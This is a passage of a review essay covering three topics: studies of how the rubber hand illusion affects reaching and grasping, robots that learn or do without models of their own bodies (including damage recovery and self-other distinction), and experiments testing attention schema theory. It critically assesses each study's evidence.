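Other experiments found that the rubber hand illusion can also affect movement. In *How many motoric body representations can we grasp?* (Kammers, Kootker and colleagues, 2009), 11 women looked at a rubber hand whose finger and thumb were 4 or 6 centimetres apart. An experimenter stroked the finger and thumb of both the rubber hand and the hidden real hand. The women then closed their eyes and grasped a cylinder. As they reached for it, their hands opened 7.1 millimetres wider if the rubber finger and thumb had been 6 centimetres apart rather than 4.

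The women opened their hands more, as though copying the posture they had seen. This is odd, because someone who overestimates how far apart their fingers already are should open them too little. The rubber hand may have changed the target for the grasp without changing the estimate of the hand's starting posture. The stroking was synchronous on every trial, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the illusion from the effect of looking at a hand with a wide grip.

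Zopf, Truong and colleagues (2011), in *Viewing and feeling touch modulates hand position for reaching*, compared synchronous and asynchronous stroking using fast reaches to a visible target. Synchronous stroking shifted the path of the hand in a direction that suggested a changed estimate of the hand's position. This result is the most direct challenge to the claim that the body schema resists the rubber hand illusion.

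The dispute is partly about what kind of movement counts as a test. Botvinick and Cohen had also found that the illusion affected movement, but Kammers and colleagues object that their participants slid a finger slowly along a table and adjusted it until they were satisfied. A conscious judgement has time to influence a movement like that, whereas the brain can plan a fast reach completely before it starts. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why fast reaches shifted in the study by Zopf and colleagues.

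The distance between the seen hand and the real one may also matter. The rubber hand was about 30 centimetres from the real one in the experiments where reaching resisted the illusion. The gap averaged about 15 centimetres in experiments that displaced the seen hand with a mirror and did find reaching errors. In the grasping experiment, the two grips differed by only 2 centimetres. The motor system may disregard a visible hand that is too far from where proprioception locates the real one, even though the visible hand still has some influence on conscious judgement.

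It is also unclear how much the illusion contributes to these errors. In *Reaching with alien limbs*, Holmes, Snijders and Spence found that seeing a rubber hand in a mirror biased people's reaches even when they had no sense that the hand was theirs. Rohde, Di Luca and Ernst (2011) repeatedly interrupted the stroking in *The Rubber Hand Illusion* to ask people where their finger was, and found that the feeling of ownership and the shift in felt position don't always occur together. A strong feeling of ownership is therefore a poor guide to where a reach will land.

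Even a clear difference between judging and reaching wouldn't prove that the brain has exactly two body models. In *Bodies in the Brain*, Kammers warns that the number of models would keep growing if every difference between responses counted as evidence for another one, and suggests looking instead at how the brain weights its sources of information for each task. With a rubber hand 30 centimetres away, giving vision a weight of one sixth would shift the estimate of the hand's position by 5 centimetres, while a weight of one hundredth would shift it by 3 millimetres. A single system that weights vision differently for each task could therefore produce both results. Under either explanation, an intervention that changes the position someone reports may not change how they control their movements.

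## Robots that learn a model of their own body, and robots that manage without one

In many robots the self-model is a separate program, so an engineer can corrupt or replace it without changing anything else, or build a robot without one and see how well it performs. With people, experimenters can mislead the body schema using a rubber hand, but they can't remove or replace the schema. Many of the robot experiments test damaged robots, because a robot that has lost part of a leg has to move differently, and any model it has of its intact body is now wrong.

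### Working out a body by experiment

In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot that had to discover its own layout. It had eight motorised joints, and its only evidence about its layout came from two tilt sensors. Its program considered any flat arrangement of eight limbs, including chains and branching trees, and repeated this cycle 16 times:

1. The robot performs an action, which is random the first time, and records how its body tilts.
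2. The program searches for 15 candidate body models, each a small physics simulation, that would have tilted in the same way during the actions so far.
3. The program looks for the action on which the 15 candidates disagree most, and the robot performs that action next.

The third step reduces the number of physical tests needed. Suppose one candidate has a leg attached to the body and another has that leg attached to the end of a different leg. An action for which both predict a tilt of 5 degrees can't show which is more accurate, but if one predicts 5 degrees and the other 20, the result will be strong evidence against at least one of them. After the last cycle, the program uses the most accurate candidate to search for joint movements that carry the simulated robot forward. The real robot then performs that gait.

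Bongard, Zykov and Lipson compared this method with two baselines that used the same number of physical actions and about the same amount of computing. In the first, the robot performed 16 random actions and the program fitted its models afterwards. The second alternated between acting and fitting, but chose each action at random. The full method found the correct body layout in 13 of 30 runs, against 7 and 8 for the baselines. The researchers then removed the lower part of one leg and restarted all three methods from the same good model of the intact body. The leg's true length was 9.7 centimetres, and the full method's estimate was wrong by 2.17 centimetres on average, against 5.60 and 4.55 centimetres for the baselines. With 30 runs each, luck could explain the gap between 8 and 13 successes, but the difference in error after the damage is too large and consistent to be luck.

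The full method still got the layout wrong in more than half of its runs. The program couldn't compare its models with the true body, but it could measure how much the candidate models disagreed. Runs that ended with more disagreement tended to have larger errors (a correlation of 0.43), so disagreement was a rough sign of a bad model. The researchers used disagreement to select the model in which they planned gaits. Those gaits generally moved the real robot forward, unlike random ones, but the distances differed from the predictions.

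The self-model certainly affects this robot's behaviour, because the robot uses it to generate its gait. But all three versions of the program had a self-model, so comparing them tests how best to acquire one. The researchers used a self-model because robots relearning to walk by physical trial and error needed hundreds or thousands of tests. Later work greatly reduced that number.

### Learning the body's shape from cameras

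More recent self-models are mostly neural networks trained on images. In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021) surrounded a four-jointed arm with five depth cameras, which measure the distance to each visible point. They collected 7,888 pairs of joint angles and body shapes as the arm moved at random. The network learned to predict, for a given set of joint angles, how far any point in space is from the robot's surface, with zero meaning that the point is on the surface.

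That one question is enough for planning. To touch a ball, a program searches for joint angles that bring the network's outputs close to zero at points on the ball. To avoid an obstacle, it rejects any joint angles that would put the robot's surface on or inside the obstacle. In 100 simulated tasks that required the arm to reach around a block, the planner produced 95 paths that the self-model predicted to be safe, and 92 of those were actually safe.

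The same network can diagnose a fault. Chen and colleagues unplugged one motor of the real arm, which left its joint stuck at 90 degrees. The arm's shape no longer matched the model's prediction, which showed that something had changed. The program then ran the model in reverse to find the joint angles that best explained the arm's actual shape. It inferred an angle of about 90 degrees for the dead joint, whatever angle the controller commanded. In another test, they attached a plastic stick to the end of the arm. The inferred angles matched the commands, which meant that the motors worked and the body's shape had changed. They updated the model with fifty new observations and about eight minutes of training.

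Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023), in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, reduced the equipment to a single ordinary camera. When they fitted an arm with a bent link, the model's predicted images stopped matching the camera's until they retrained the model. This study and the earlier one measured recovery by the accuracy of the model's predictions, which is not quite the same as the arm being able to do its task again. Hu, Chen and Lipson (2022), in *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation*, mounted the camera on a 12-joint robot, which learned to predict its own motion from this first-person view. It could also detect a damaged part and adapt its behaviour. Hu, Yu and Tan (2024), in *Self-Modeling Robots by Photographing*, used ordinary photographs to build a model that also divides the body into links and predicts how each one moves.

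### Picking out the robot's own body

In these studies, each arm was the only body in the camera's view. A robot that works among people first has to identify which body in view is its own, and it can't use a self-model for this if it hasn't learned one yet. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) solved this problem in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* for a humanoid with 29 joints, watched by a fixed camera.

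The method relies on timing. In every video frame, segmentation software cuts out two unlabeled silhouettes, one of the robot and one of a person or another robot. The robot also has its joint angles and heading for that moment. One of the two silhouettes must fit those values, whereas silhouettes from other moments usually won't, because the robot has moved.

One neural network turns the joint angles and heading into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each silhouette. The similarity s between the lists determines how much weight w each silhouette receives:

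w₁ = exp(s₁/τ) / [exp(s₁/τ) + exp(s₂/τ)]

The constant τ is 0.003, which makes the choice very sharp. If the similarities are 0.80 and 0.79, the first silhouette gets about 97 per cent of the weight. The weighted mixture of the two then stands for the whole frame. Training rewards the networks when the joint angles match the mixture from their own frame better than the mixtures from 31 other frames. Picking the other body doesn't help with this, since its pose says nothing about the robot's joints. (The method should therefore struggle with a person who copied the robot's every move.)

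After training, the system picked the right silhouette in 99.7 per cent of test frames with a person and 99.5 per cent of simulated frames with a second, identical robot. The second result matters more, because there the system can't succeed by learning what a robot looks like. When Chen and colleagues gave the two silhouettes equal weight in training, accuracy fell to 75 per cent with a person and 96 per cent with a second robot.

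They also gave the scene and the joint angles to general vision-language models, which take both images and text. There were two candidates, so a guess would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| System | Robot and person | Two identical robots |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 43.1% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.9% | 59.4% |
| LLaVA v1.6 | 77.0% | 48.8% |
| Trained matching system | 99.7% | 99.5% |

The scores with two robots suggest that these models made little use of the joint angles. The scores with a person are harder to interpret. Simply choosing the robot-shaped body should produce a high score there, yet GPT-5.5 did worse than guessing and the much older LLaVA did best. How the question was presented may have affected the scores as much as the models' ability did. The models also had no training on the task, while the matching system had thousands of frames from the same camera.

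### From a body model to a movement

The chosen silhouettes became the training data for the humanoid's self-model, a network that uses the robot's joint angles and position to estimate how densely the robot's body fills any point in space. To train it, Chen and colleagues traced lines from the camera through the scene, added up the predicted density along each line to produce a silhouette, and compared that silhouette with the one chosen in the first stage.

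A separate version of the model predicts only the left hand. For joint angles q, the hand's position is the average of many sample points x, each weighted by its predicted density d:

c(q) = Σ d(x, q)·x / Σ d(x, q)

The program can calculate how c would shift if any joint turned slightly. Suppose turning the elbow by one degree would bring the predicted hand 4 millimetres closer to a lamp, while turning the wrist by one degree would take it 1 millimetre further away. These rates of change are the gradient. The program uses them to turn the simulated elbow forwards a little and the wrist backwards a little, then recalculates, and it repeats this until the joint angles put the predicted hand at the lamp. The target is the lamp's position, and the self-model supplies the estimate of the hand's position, so no engineer has to give the program the lengths of the arm's links.

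The real robot reached a small night-light in 44 of 50 trials. Chen and colleagues counted a reach as successful if the centre of the hand came within 10 centimetres, close enough for the hand to switch on the light, and the average error was about 5 centimetres. In a harder task, the arm had to pass through a round hole in a board. Following the gradient would have driven the arm into the board, so a planner tried many intermediate poses and used the self-model to discard those that would collide. This worked in 10 of 14 set-ups. The robot also copied whole-body poses from video of a person, but it had to be held up because the model describes the body's shape and not its weight or balance.

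To find out how much the self-model depends on the first stage, Chen and colleagues swapped some of the robot's silhouettes for those of the other body. They scored each resulting model by its overlap with the true body, where 1 is a perfect match. The overlap was 0.90 with every label right, 0.87 with 90 per cent right, 0.77 with 80 per cent and 0.52 with 60 per cent. At 50 per cent, when the labels no longer distinguish the two bodies, it was 0.11. A few wrong labels left the robot's outline recognisable but added a faint patch of "self" around the other body. With more wrong labels, the model no longer separated the two bodies. The test didn't measure reaching, so it doesn't show how many labels could be wrong before the robot started to miss the light.

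### Swapping one part of the model

In *Analytic Robot Self-Model* (October 2026), Chen and Tan traced how an error in a robot's self-model affects its movement. Their model gives the position and direction of each joint's axis, from which ordinary geometry gives the position of the hand. To find the axes, they moved one joint at a time and measured how the end of the arm moved, because that motion depends only on the turning joint's axis and angle.

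On a real six-jointed arm, the self-model predicted the position of the end of the arm with a median error of 6.4 millimetres, compared with 11.7 for a calibrated version of the standard model. But it reached less accurately on the 12 targets that both models could handle, missing by 6.0 millimetres compared with 4.8 for the standard model. Feedback from an external marker brought the self-model's error down to 4.3 millimetres over the 14 targets it could handle.

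In the most informative test, Chen and Tan made two self-models of a simulated seven-jointed arm, identical except for the joint axes. One model's axes came from measurements of the arm's motion, and the other's came from fitting camera images. The two models generated almost equally good pictures, but the one with image-based axes misplaced the end of the arm by an average of 34.2 millimetres, compared with 2.5 for the other. When a controller used each model to reach 200 targets, the image-based axes made every reach less accurate and raised the average error from 2.3 to 7.6 millimetres.

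Nothing else differed, so the change in reaching must come from the axes. The robot could not have discovered the problem by checking its model, because both models predicted that the planned joint angles would bring the arm to within about 0.03 millimetres of the target. A self-model can therefore send the arm to the wrong place even when it looks right in every picture and is consistent with the plans made from it.

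### Recovering with an old model, or with a map of gaits

A damaged robot may not need to identify the damage, which takes time. Any gait that keeps a broken leg off the ground should work about as well on the damaged robot as it would have on the intact one. *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* (Koos, Cully and Mouret, 2013) applies this idea to a six-legged robot with 18 motors. The robot keeps its simulation of the undamaged body uncorrected and learns for which gaits the simulation is inaccurate.

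For a gait c, let F_self(c) be the distance that the simulation predicts and F_real(c) the distance that the robot measures when it tries the gait. The error is

T(c) = |F_self(c) − F_real(c)|

If the simulation predicts 70 centimetres and the robot covers 10, the error is 60 centimetres. From 25 such tests, a program learns to predict the error from the pattern of feet touching the ground. It then searches the simulation for fast gaits with a low predicted error. After a leg loses power, this search shifts towards gaits that hardly use the leg, though no part of the program records which leg has failed.

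The whole process took about 20 minutes. A standard gait carried the intact robot 78 centimetres in three seconds and the damaged robot at most 26. T-Resilience found gaits that covered between 30 and 65 centimetres, depending on the damage. Koos and colleagues also tried their own version of the 2006 self-modelling method, which found no working gait for any of the three kinds of damage they tested. Sometimes it inferred the wrong body, and sometimes a gait that worked in simulation failed on the floor, which also happened with the intact robot. The comparison is slightly unfair to the older method, which its inventors had designed for a robot with eight motors, but it shows how hard it is to identify a whole body from a few movements.

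An outdated model also has limits. When the robot lost a hind leg, the fast gaits in the simulation mostly relied on that leg, and the robot tipped over in about half of the 25 tests. T-Resilience then did no better than a simple search without a self-model. Koos and colleagues suggest updating the self-model in such cases.

Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, did nearly all the work before the robot was damaged. They tested millions of gaits in a simulation of an intact six-legged robot and stored about 13,000 of the best in a map. The map arranges gaits by the share of time each of the six feet spends on the ground, so gaits that use the legs in similar ways are neighbours. It also stores a predicted speed for each gait.

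When the robot slows down, it tries a promising gait from the map. Suppose the map predicts 0.30 metres per second and the robot reaches 0.04. The program lowers its prediction for that gait and, to a lesser degree, for neighbouring gaits, which probably depend on the same bad leg. The robot then tries a gait from a region of the map where predicted speeds are still high. It stops searching when a gait it has tested reaches 90 per cent of the best speed the map still predicts.

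With legs shortened, unpowered or missing, the robot typically needed eight trials and about a minute to find a new gait. The damage had slowed its ordinary gait from 0.24 metres per second to between 0.03 and 0.05, and the new gaits reached between 0.17 and 0.24. This largely answers the old objection that trial and error takes hundreds of physical tests. The robot recovers without diagnosing the damage, but it relies on a map computed in advance with a self-model, in this case a simulation of its body. It carries only the map, not the simulation.

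Such a map takes a lot of computing and suits only the robot it was made for. *Nine Trials to Recover* (2026) examines how well a damaged soft robot can recover with no map and only nine complete trials. Even then, a search that used each result to choose the next trial did better than choosing trials at random.

### Knowledge built into a policy

Some robots adapt without an explicit model or a map. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained one policy on a wide variety of randomly generated simulated robots, with two or four legs and with or without wheels. The policy receives no description of the body it controls, but it does receive a long record of recent sensor readings and commands. That record contains evidence about the body because, for example, the same command moves a heavy robot less than a light one.

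The policy scored an average of 0.96 out of 1 for progress towards a goal on ten robot designs it had never controlled. Policies trained specifically for each robot scored 0.99. Another policy, which received the robot's measurements but could look back only 64 time steps, scored 0.78. This comparison is better evidence for the value of a long memory than against body models, because nobody tested a policy with both the measurements and the long memory. The first policy also coped with changes it hadn't been trained on. For example, a four-legged robot with a locked knee walked on its other three legs.

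The policy may have learned a self-model. Liu and colleagues recorded its activations while it controlled four different humanoids. The activations were similar during the first second, but by the fifth they had separated into four clusters, one for each body. They conclude that the policy forms a stable internal model of each body. The clusters show that the activations carry information about which body the policy is controlling. But different bodies also move differently, so the clusters might reflect the movements rather than a representation that guides them. A stronger test would shift the activations from one body's cluster to another's and check whether the gait changed to suit the second body.

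*Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (2025) takes a similar approach to amputation. A single policy learned to choose actions from recent sensor readings, using examples of successful movement from four specialised controllers. These controllers were for an intact robot and for robots missing one, two or four limbs. In tests on a real robot with three kinds of damage absent from its training examples, the policy always moved the robot further forward than the original controller did.

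Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026), in *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning*, looked for a self-model inside ordinary policies and intervened on what they found. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk, then turn on the spot, then hop, and repeated the sequence many times. They grouped the network's units by how strongly their activity rose and fell together. The largest group changed much less between behaviours than the rest of the network. This difference was much smaller in robots that only learned to walk. They call the stable group a "self", arguing that the robot's body is the only thing all the tasks have in common.

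When Jhunjhunwala and colleagues disabled the stable group as the robot moved on to a new behaviour, performance fell further than when they disabled an equally large group of other units. Freezing the stable group did less harm than freezing the others. So these units matter for control, and what they hold is useful for more than one behaviour. The results don't establish that the units represent the body, because the tasks also shared a floor, gravity and the same physics. A group of units that tracked contact with the ground would be just as stable, and losing it would harm performance just as much. Changing the robot's body while keeping its surroundings the same would help to separate these possibilities.

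A robot can also combine a policy with a separate predictive model. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) uses the model mainly to detect when the robot needs more training. When researchers halved the gear ratio of one joint in a simulated walking figure, the model's prediction errors jumped, which triggered further training. Most measures were returning to normal within about two minutes of simulated time.

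### What a separate model adds

Even if a policy can adapt to a missing leg on its own, one advantage of a separate self-model is that other programs can use it. Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues (2026), in *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials*, point out that a method that only adjusts the policy can't help a robot sense its own forces. Their soft robotic wrist estimates the forces on it from how far its flexible parts have bent, and a cut or a burn changes that relationship. The system holds a set of predictions for different kinds of damage and learns how to weight them from a few seconds of data. This reduced the error in its force estimates by 90 per cent, and any controller could use the corrected estimates.

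In *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?*, Iqbal and Kumar (2026) tested the value of a separate model more directly. They simulated four-legged Go2 robots and H1 humanoids, with weakened motors, extra loads or slippery feet. On each mission, a planner could choose a short route over hazards, a mixed route or a long easy one, or decline to go. The robot first crossed two fairly safe stretches of ground as a test. Every version of the planner received the results and learned from the same experience with other damaged robots.

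The versions differed in what the learned component gave the planner. A decision policy scored the options to indicate which to take. An outcome model predicted the consequences of each route, either for the whole route at once or by predicting the robot's chance of crossing each type of terrain and multiplying the chances together. The terrain-based form is an unusual self-model because it describes what the robot can still do without identifying which motor is weak.

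In an example from Iqbal and Kumar, the policy gives the mixed route a score of 0.62, the detour 0.25 and declining 0.10. The outcome model gives the mixed route a 0.84 chance of success. For the detour, which has six easy stretches at 0.995 each, it gives 0.995⁶, or 0.97. Suppose the mission now takes the robot near people and the planner has to be more careful. The policy's score for the mixed route no longer beats declining by a wide enough margin, so the robot stays where it is. The planner with the outcome model rejects the mixed route, which falls short of the new standard, and chooses the detour, which still meets it.

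Iqbal and Kumar limited the share of all missions in which the planner could choose a route that the robot was unlikely to complete. The limit applies to the choice of route and doesn't cap the number of falls. They also trained policies with a fixed penalty for choosing such routes. The table gives the percentage of missions that the robots declined, and the penalty row uses whichever of four penalties worked best in each column.

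| What the planner receives | Go2, 10% limit | Go2, 5% | Go2, 2% | H1, 10% limit | H1, 5% | H1, 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's scores | 8.7 | 31.8 | 60.7 | 32.4 | 56.6 | 81.8 |
| Policy with best penalty | 6.8 | 8.2 | 16.1 | 24.8 | 40.8 | 71.5 |
| Predictions by route | 6.5 | 7.1 | 10.6 | 21.4 | 34.9 | 71.5 |
| Predictions by terrain | 6.9 | 7.7 | 11.7 | 22.3 | 36.4 | 59.9 |

At the 5 per cent limit, outcome models cut the share of missions declined from about 32 per cent to between 7 and 8 per cent on the Go2, and from 57 per cent to between 35 and 36 per cent on the H1. With no limit, the policy and the outcome models had matched the best possible choice equally often. So the policy hadn't obviously learned less about the damaged robot, but its scores weren't much use once the requirement changed.

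A good penalty recovers most of the benefit on the Go2 and some of it on the H1. But the best penalty differed at each limit, and each required training a new policy. A single outcome model worked for all three limits after an adjustment to the planner's safety margin. This fits the condition in Wentworth's theorem that a model is useful when later information can select among many tasks.

The model also has to be current. Iqbal and Kumar measured how well different sources of information ranked the hazardous terrains, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model of the undamaged robot scored about 0.60 on both platforms. The average record of other damaged robots scored 0.67 for the Go2 and 0.75 for the H1, and adding the two test crossings raised these scores to 0.87 and 0.86. A robot relying on its old self-model would therefore have judged these hazards worse than one that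 assumed it was typical of damaged robots. The old model in T-Resilience was useful because the robot kept testing it and learned where it was unreliable.

The researchers did all of this in simulation, and they combined the results of separate crossings instead of running complete routes. They also raise the most important objection, which is that a policy given the risk limit as an input might learn to switch to the detour on its own. None of the policies they tested had that input. Their result shows that this planner did better with predictions it could reuse, but they don't claim that changing risk limits make an outcome model necessary.

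## The attention schema theory and its evidence in people

An engineer can make a robot's self-model worse and measure how far its arm misses, but nobody can do the same to a person's model of their own attention, if people have one. Michael Graziano, the Princeton neuroscientist who developed attention schema theory, and his colleagues therefore study cases where the model has probably failed on its own. In these cases, something draws a person's attention but the person doesn't know they have seen it.

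### How the theory works

Suppose someone is looking at an apple on a crowded table. The theory describes five steps:

1. Signals about the apple, the plates and the wall compete for the brain's limited processing. A bright or sudden stimulus can win through its own strength, which psychologists call exogenous attention. A signal can also win because it suits the person's goals, which is endogenous attention.
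2. The apple wins. The brain processes it more deeply than its surroundings, and it has more influence on memory, decisions and movement. "Attention" here means this advantage, which can shift without any movement of the eyes.
3. The brain builds a simplified model of this process, the attention schema, and keeps updating it. The schema describes where attention is now, how it tends to move and what usually follows from it. It contains nothing about neurons.
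4. The brain uses the schema to hold attention in place, move it or withdraw it.
5. When the person considers their relation to the apple, they draw on the schema. It describes something inside them that takes hold of the apple and has no physical parts, so they report a non-physical awareness of it.

The apple's colour and shape are part of the visual system's model of the apple, not part of the schema. In *Attention control and the attention schema theory of consciousness*, Wilterson, Kemper and colleagues (2020) propose that the schema adds one more piece of information, that the person is aware of the apple, much as colour processing adds that the apple is red. They reject the idea that information becomes conscious by entering the schema.

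The brain probably models its own memory and decisions too. Graziano, Guterstam and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a standard model of consciousness*, single out attention because it is the most closely correlated with awareness. People can be aware of something without remembering or deciding anything, but they are rarely aware of something they aren't attending to. Attention and awareness are also both selective, vary in degree, and can apply to thoughts and emotions as well as sights and sounds. But attention might share these features with awareness because it helps cause awareness, without the brain modelling attention.

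### Control, other minds and awareness

The theory makes three claims. The control claim is that the brain directs attention better because it has a model of attention. The social claim is that people use a similar model to follow what others are attending to and predict what they will do. The awareness claim is that people believe they have a non-physical experience because of what the model contains. Graziano (2022), in *A conceptual framework for consciousness*, compares these with three uses of the body schema, which helps people move, make sense of other people's postures and describe their own.

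Each claim could be true without the others. The brain might control attention with a model that people can't consult. People might track each other's attention from faces and gestures without modelling their own. They might describe awareness as non-physical for an unrelated reason, such as religious teaching. Evidence that a model helps to control attention is therefore not evidence about where beliefs in awareness come from.

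Graziano and colleagues describe an experiment that provides some evidence for the social claim. People judged how an object might tip over while a pictured face gazed at it. Their judgements were consistent with a gentle force from the face pushing the object, although they showed no knowledge of assuming this. The effect disappeared when the face wore a blindfold, or when people believed it was looking at something further away.

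*Temporo-parietal cortex involved in modeling one's own and others' attention* argues that a good model of someone else's attention should cover both the direction of their gaze and other features, such as how quickly their attention moves from one thing to another. *An action-observation method for studying social perception* describes a study in which researchers filmed actors reaching for one of two lights. Sometimes one light came on and the actor reached for it, and sometimes both came on and the actor chose. Graziano and colleagues report that people who watched such videos picked up, without realising it, whether the light had drawn the actor's attention or the actor had directed it. But the chosen reaches were more curved and took longer to reach peak acceleration, so the viewers may have responded to these differences without modelling anyone's attention.

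### Why a useful model can be inaccurate

The visual system represents white light as bright and colourless, although white light is a mixture of many wavelengths. People who learn this still see white the same way. Graziano argues that all the brain's models simplify in this way because the brain benefits from computing them quickly and with little energy. *Bayesian theories of consciousness* likewise notes that controlling attention doesn't require a fully detailed representation.

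However, the model can be inaccurate only about some things, because an error about where attention is or where it would go next would make control worse.

Leaving out neurons does no such harm, but leaving out a mechanism is different from denying that attention has one. Someone who doesn't know how a fridge works doesn't usually conclude that it works by non-physical means. In 2016 Graziano suggested how the omission might lead to denial, using his thought experiment about a robot looking at an apple. The robot's models of its body and the apple include physical properties such as size and shape. Its attention schema includes none, so the robot reports that its mental hold on the apple has no physical properties. This makes sense for a machine that treats its models as complete, but the theory still needs evidence that people make the same inference.

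### Attention to a cue that people don't see

If awareness of a stimulus means that the schema has registered attention to it, when people attend to something without being aware of it, their schema has not registered that attention. Their attention should still respond to the stimulus, but they should control their attention less well. Webb, Kean and Graziano (2016) tested this in three experiments in *Effects of Awareness on the Control of Attention*.

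In the first, 75 people looked at the centre of a screen. On two thirds of trials a white spot, the cue, flashed to the left or right for 50 milliseconds. A white ring then appeared on each side, and the ring around the cue's position could stop people from seeing it. People reported seeing the cue on 30 per cent of trials when the rings came immediately after it, and on 80 per cent when there was a gap of 50 milliseconds. Finally a slightly tilted line appeared in one of the rings, and people pressed a key to show which way it leaned. The cue didn't predict where the line would be.

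Webb and colleagues measured attention by reaction time:

Δt = (average time when the line was on the opposite side from the cue) − (average time when it was on the same side)

If people took 690 milliseconds on the opposite side and 660 on the same side, Δt would be 30 milliseconds, and the cue would have drawn attention to its own side. The line appeared at one of five delays, from 165 to 590 milliseconds after the cue. Δt didn't change significantly across the delays when people could see the cue, but it changed a great deal when the rings hid it. At 270 milliseconds, Δt was larger with a hidden cue than with a visible one. Averaged over all the delays, a visible cue did not draw significantly more or less attention than a hidden one.

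Another 75 people did the same task, but nobody asked them whether they had seen the cue, so they had no reason to attend to it. With a visible cue, people at first attended to the cue's side. By 485 milliseconds their attention had shifted away, and they were slower to respond on that side. Psychologists call this inhibition of return. With a hidden cue, their attention to that side faded without this later slowing.

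Together, these two experiments provide the best evidence in the study. When people could see the cue, their attention stayed on it if it mattered to the task and moved away if it didn't. When they couldn't see it, their attention changed over time in much the same way in both tasks, with no significant difference at any delay.

In the last experiment, the cue was a single, barely visible dark pixel with either high or low contrast against the background, and the target appeared 50 milliseconds after it. Among 26 people, contrast affected attention more when they were sure they had not seen the pixel than when they were sure they had. Webb and colleagues had predicted this by analogy with the arm, which is easier to push off course when the brain lacks a good model of it.

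Webb and colleagues describe attention to a hidden cue as wobbling, which is more than their data show. They tested a different group of 15 people at each delay, so the results show that the average effect depended on the delay, not that any one person's attention wobbled. Researchers also disagree about whether inhibition of return can occur without awareness, and Webb and colleagues accept that their experiment may have missed a small effect.

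### Learning where to attend

Wilterson and colleagues tested whether people could learn to shift their attention away from a cue. The cue, a red ring, flashed at one of ten positions on a screen, and then a grid of black rings replaced it. Half a second after the cue, a tilted line appeared in one of the black rings. For each person, the line appeared on a fixed side of the cue, such as the right, on 70 per cent of trials, on the other side on 15 per cent, and exactly where the cue had been on the remaining 15 per cent.

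This design separates two effects. Faster responses at the cue's position show that the cue pulled attention to itself. Faster responses on the likely side than on the unlikely side show that people had learned to shift attention. Wilterson and colleagues made the cue black so that people didn't notice it before the black grid appeared.

| What people knew | People | Pull towards the cue | Shift to the likely side |
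|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the cue and knew the rule | 28 | 7.3 ms | 8.9 ms |
| Saw the cue but didn't know the rule | 25 | 13.8 ms | 10.4 ms |
| Didn't see the cue, 200 trials | 27 | 7.4 ms | 3.8 ms, not significant |
| Didn't see the cue, last 100 of 600 trials | 36 | not reported | 10.7 ms |

Wilterson and colleagues had predicted that people would need to be aware of the cue but wouldn't need to know the rule. To shift attention to the right of the cue, the brain needs to register where the cue has just drawn attention. According to the theory, if someone is unaware of the cue, their schema lacks this information. The task doesn't require people to control any attention they pay to the rule, so awareness of the rule makes no difference.

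The evidence for this contrast is weaker than it looks in the table. The shift was significant with a visible cue but not with a hidden one, and Wilterson and colleagues did not test whether the two results differed. The difference is 6.6 milliseconds, and their figures imply a standard error of about 5.2, so it could easily be chance. The longer experiment helps, because 36 people showed no clear shift in their first 500 trials with a hidden cue, whereas 200 trials had been enough to show one with a visible cue. Wilterson and colleagues also cite similar results from McCormick in 1997 and from Travers, Frith and Shea in 2018.

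Two further experiments examined what people learn when they can see the cue. Eye tracking showed that eye movements did not explain the shift. People also learned to attend to one side of the cue, wherever it appeared, rather than to one side of the screen. Then 44 people practised with cues at 16 positions before seeing cues at six new ones. For the first 77 trials at the new positions, they were 13.7 milliseconds faster on the side of the cue that had been likely during practice. The effect then faded, as it should have, because the new cues didn't predict where the line would be.

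Wilterson and colleagues compare this to how people who have learned to reach against a force apply that learning in new directions. The result is good evidence that people learned a general rule, but the rule could be about the display. A rule such as "lines usually appear to the right of rings" would work as well at new positions as a model of the person's own attention.

### Other studies and the brain

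Graziano and colleagues also draw on a 2006 study by Tsushima, Sasaki and Watanabe, in which a distracting stimulus took more attention away from the task when people were unaware of it. This result makes sense if the brain can't suppress attention it hasn't registered. It is harder to explain if awareness is just a high level of attention.

More recent work supports a link between awareness and attention but doesn't test for a schema. Attention samples a scene rhythmically, and *Visual Awareness Fine-tunes Brain's Dynamic Attentional Sampling Process* (Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2025) reports that Jiang Yi and colleagues found awareness makes this sampling more precise and changes its speed. *Neither exogenous, nor endogenous* used emotional faces as cues and found that some goal-directed attention to threat depended on people being aware of the link between cue and target. Wilterson and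 colleagues' finding that people needn't know the rule may therefore not apply to every task.

*Fronto-parietal networks shape human conscious report through attention gain and reorienting* summarises evidence that endogenous attention does little to support conscious perception, while exogenous attention is necessary for it but not sufficient. This evidence doesn't contradict the control claim, which is about whether awareness helps people to direct attention, not whether directing attention makes them aware.

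Graziano and colleagues' first-pass hypothesis is that the temporoparietal junction, an area towards the back and side of the brain, helps to build the attention schema. Damage to this area on the right side can cause hemispatial neglect, in which patients lose awareness of one side of space. The area is also active when people judge what others are aware of, and several attention networks pass through it. The theory would predict this overlap, but so many networks meet there that the functions may just be close together rather than related.

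### Objections to the control claim

One objection is that people can guide their attention without awareness. The theory allows for some of this, but the result in the last row of the table is difficult to explain. People who had never noticed the cue eventually shifted their attention about as much as people who could see it.

Wilterson and colleagues speculate that the brain may learn in two ways, quickly with a model and slowly without one. This is reasonable, but unless the idea also makes a prediction that could fail, it could explain away almost any control that survives without awareness. One possible prediction is that slow learning without a model shouldn't carry over to new positions. They tested new positions only with a visible cue.

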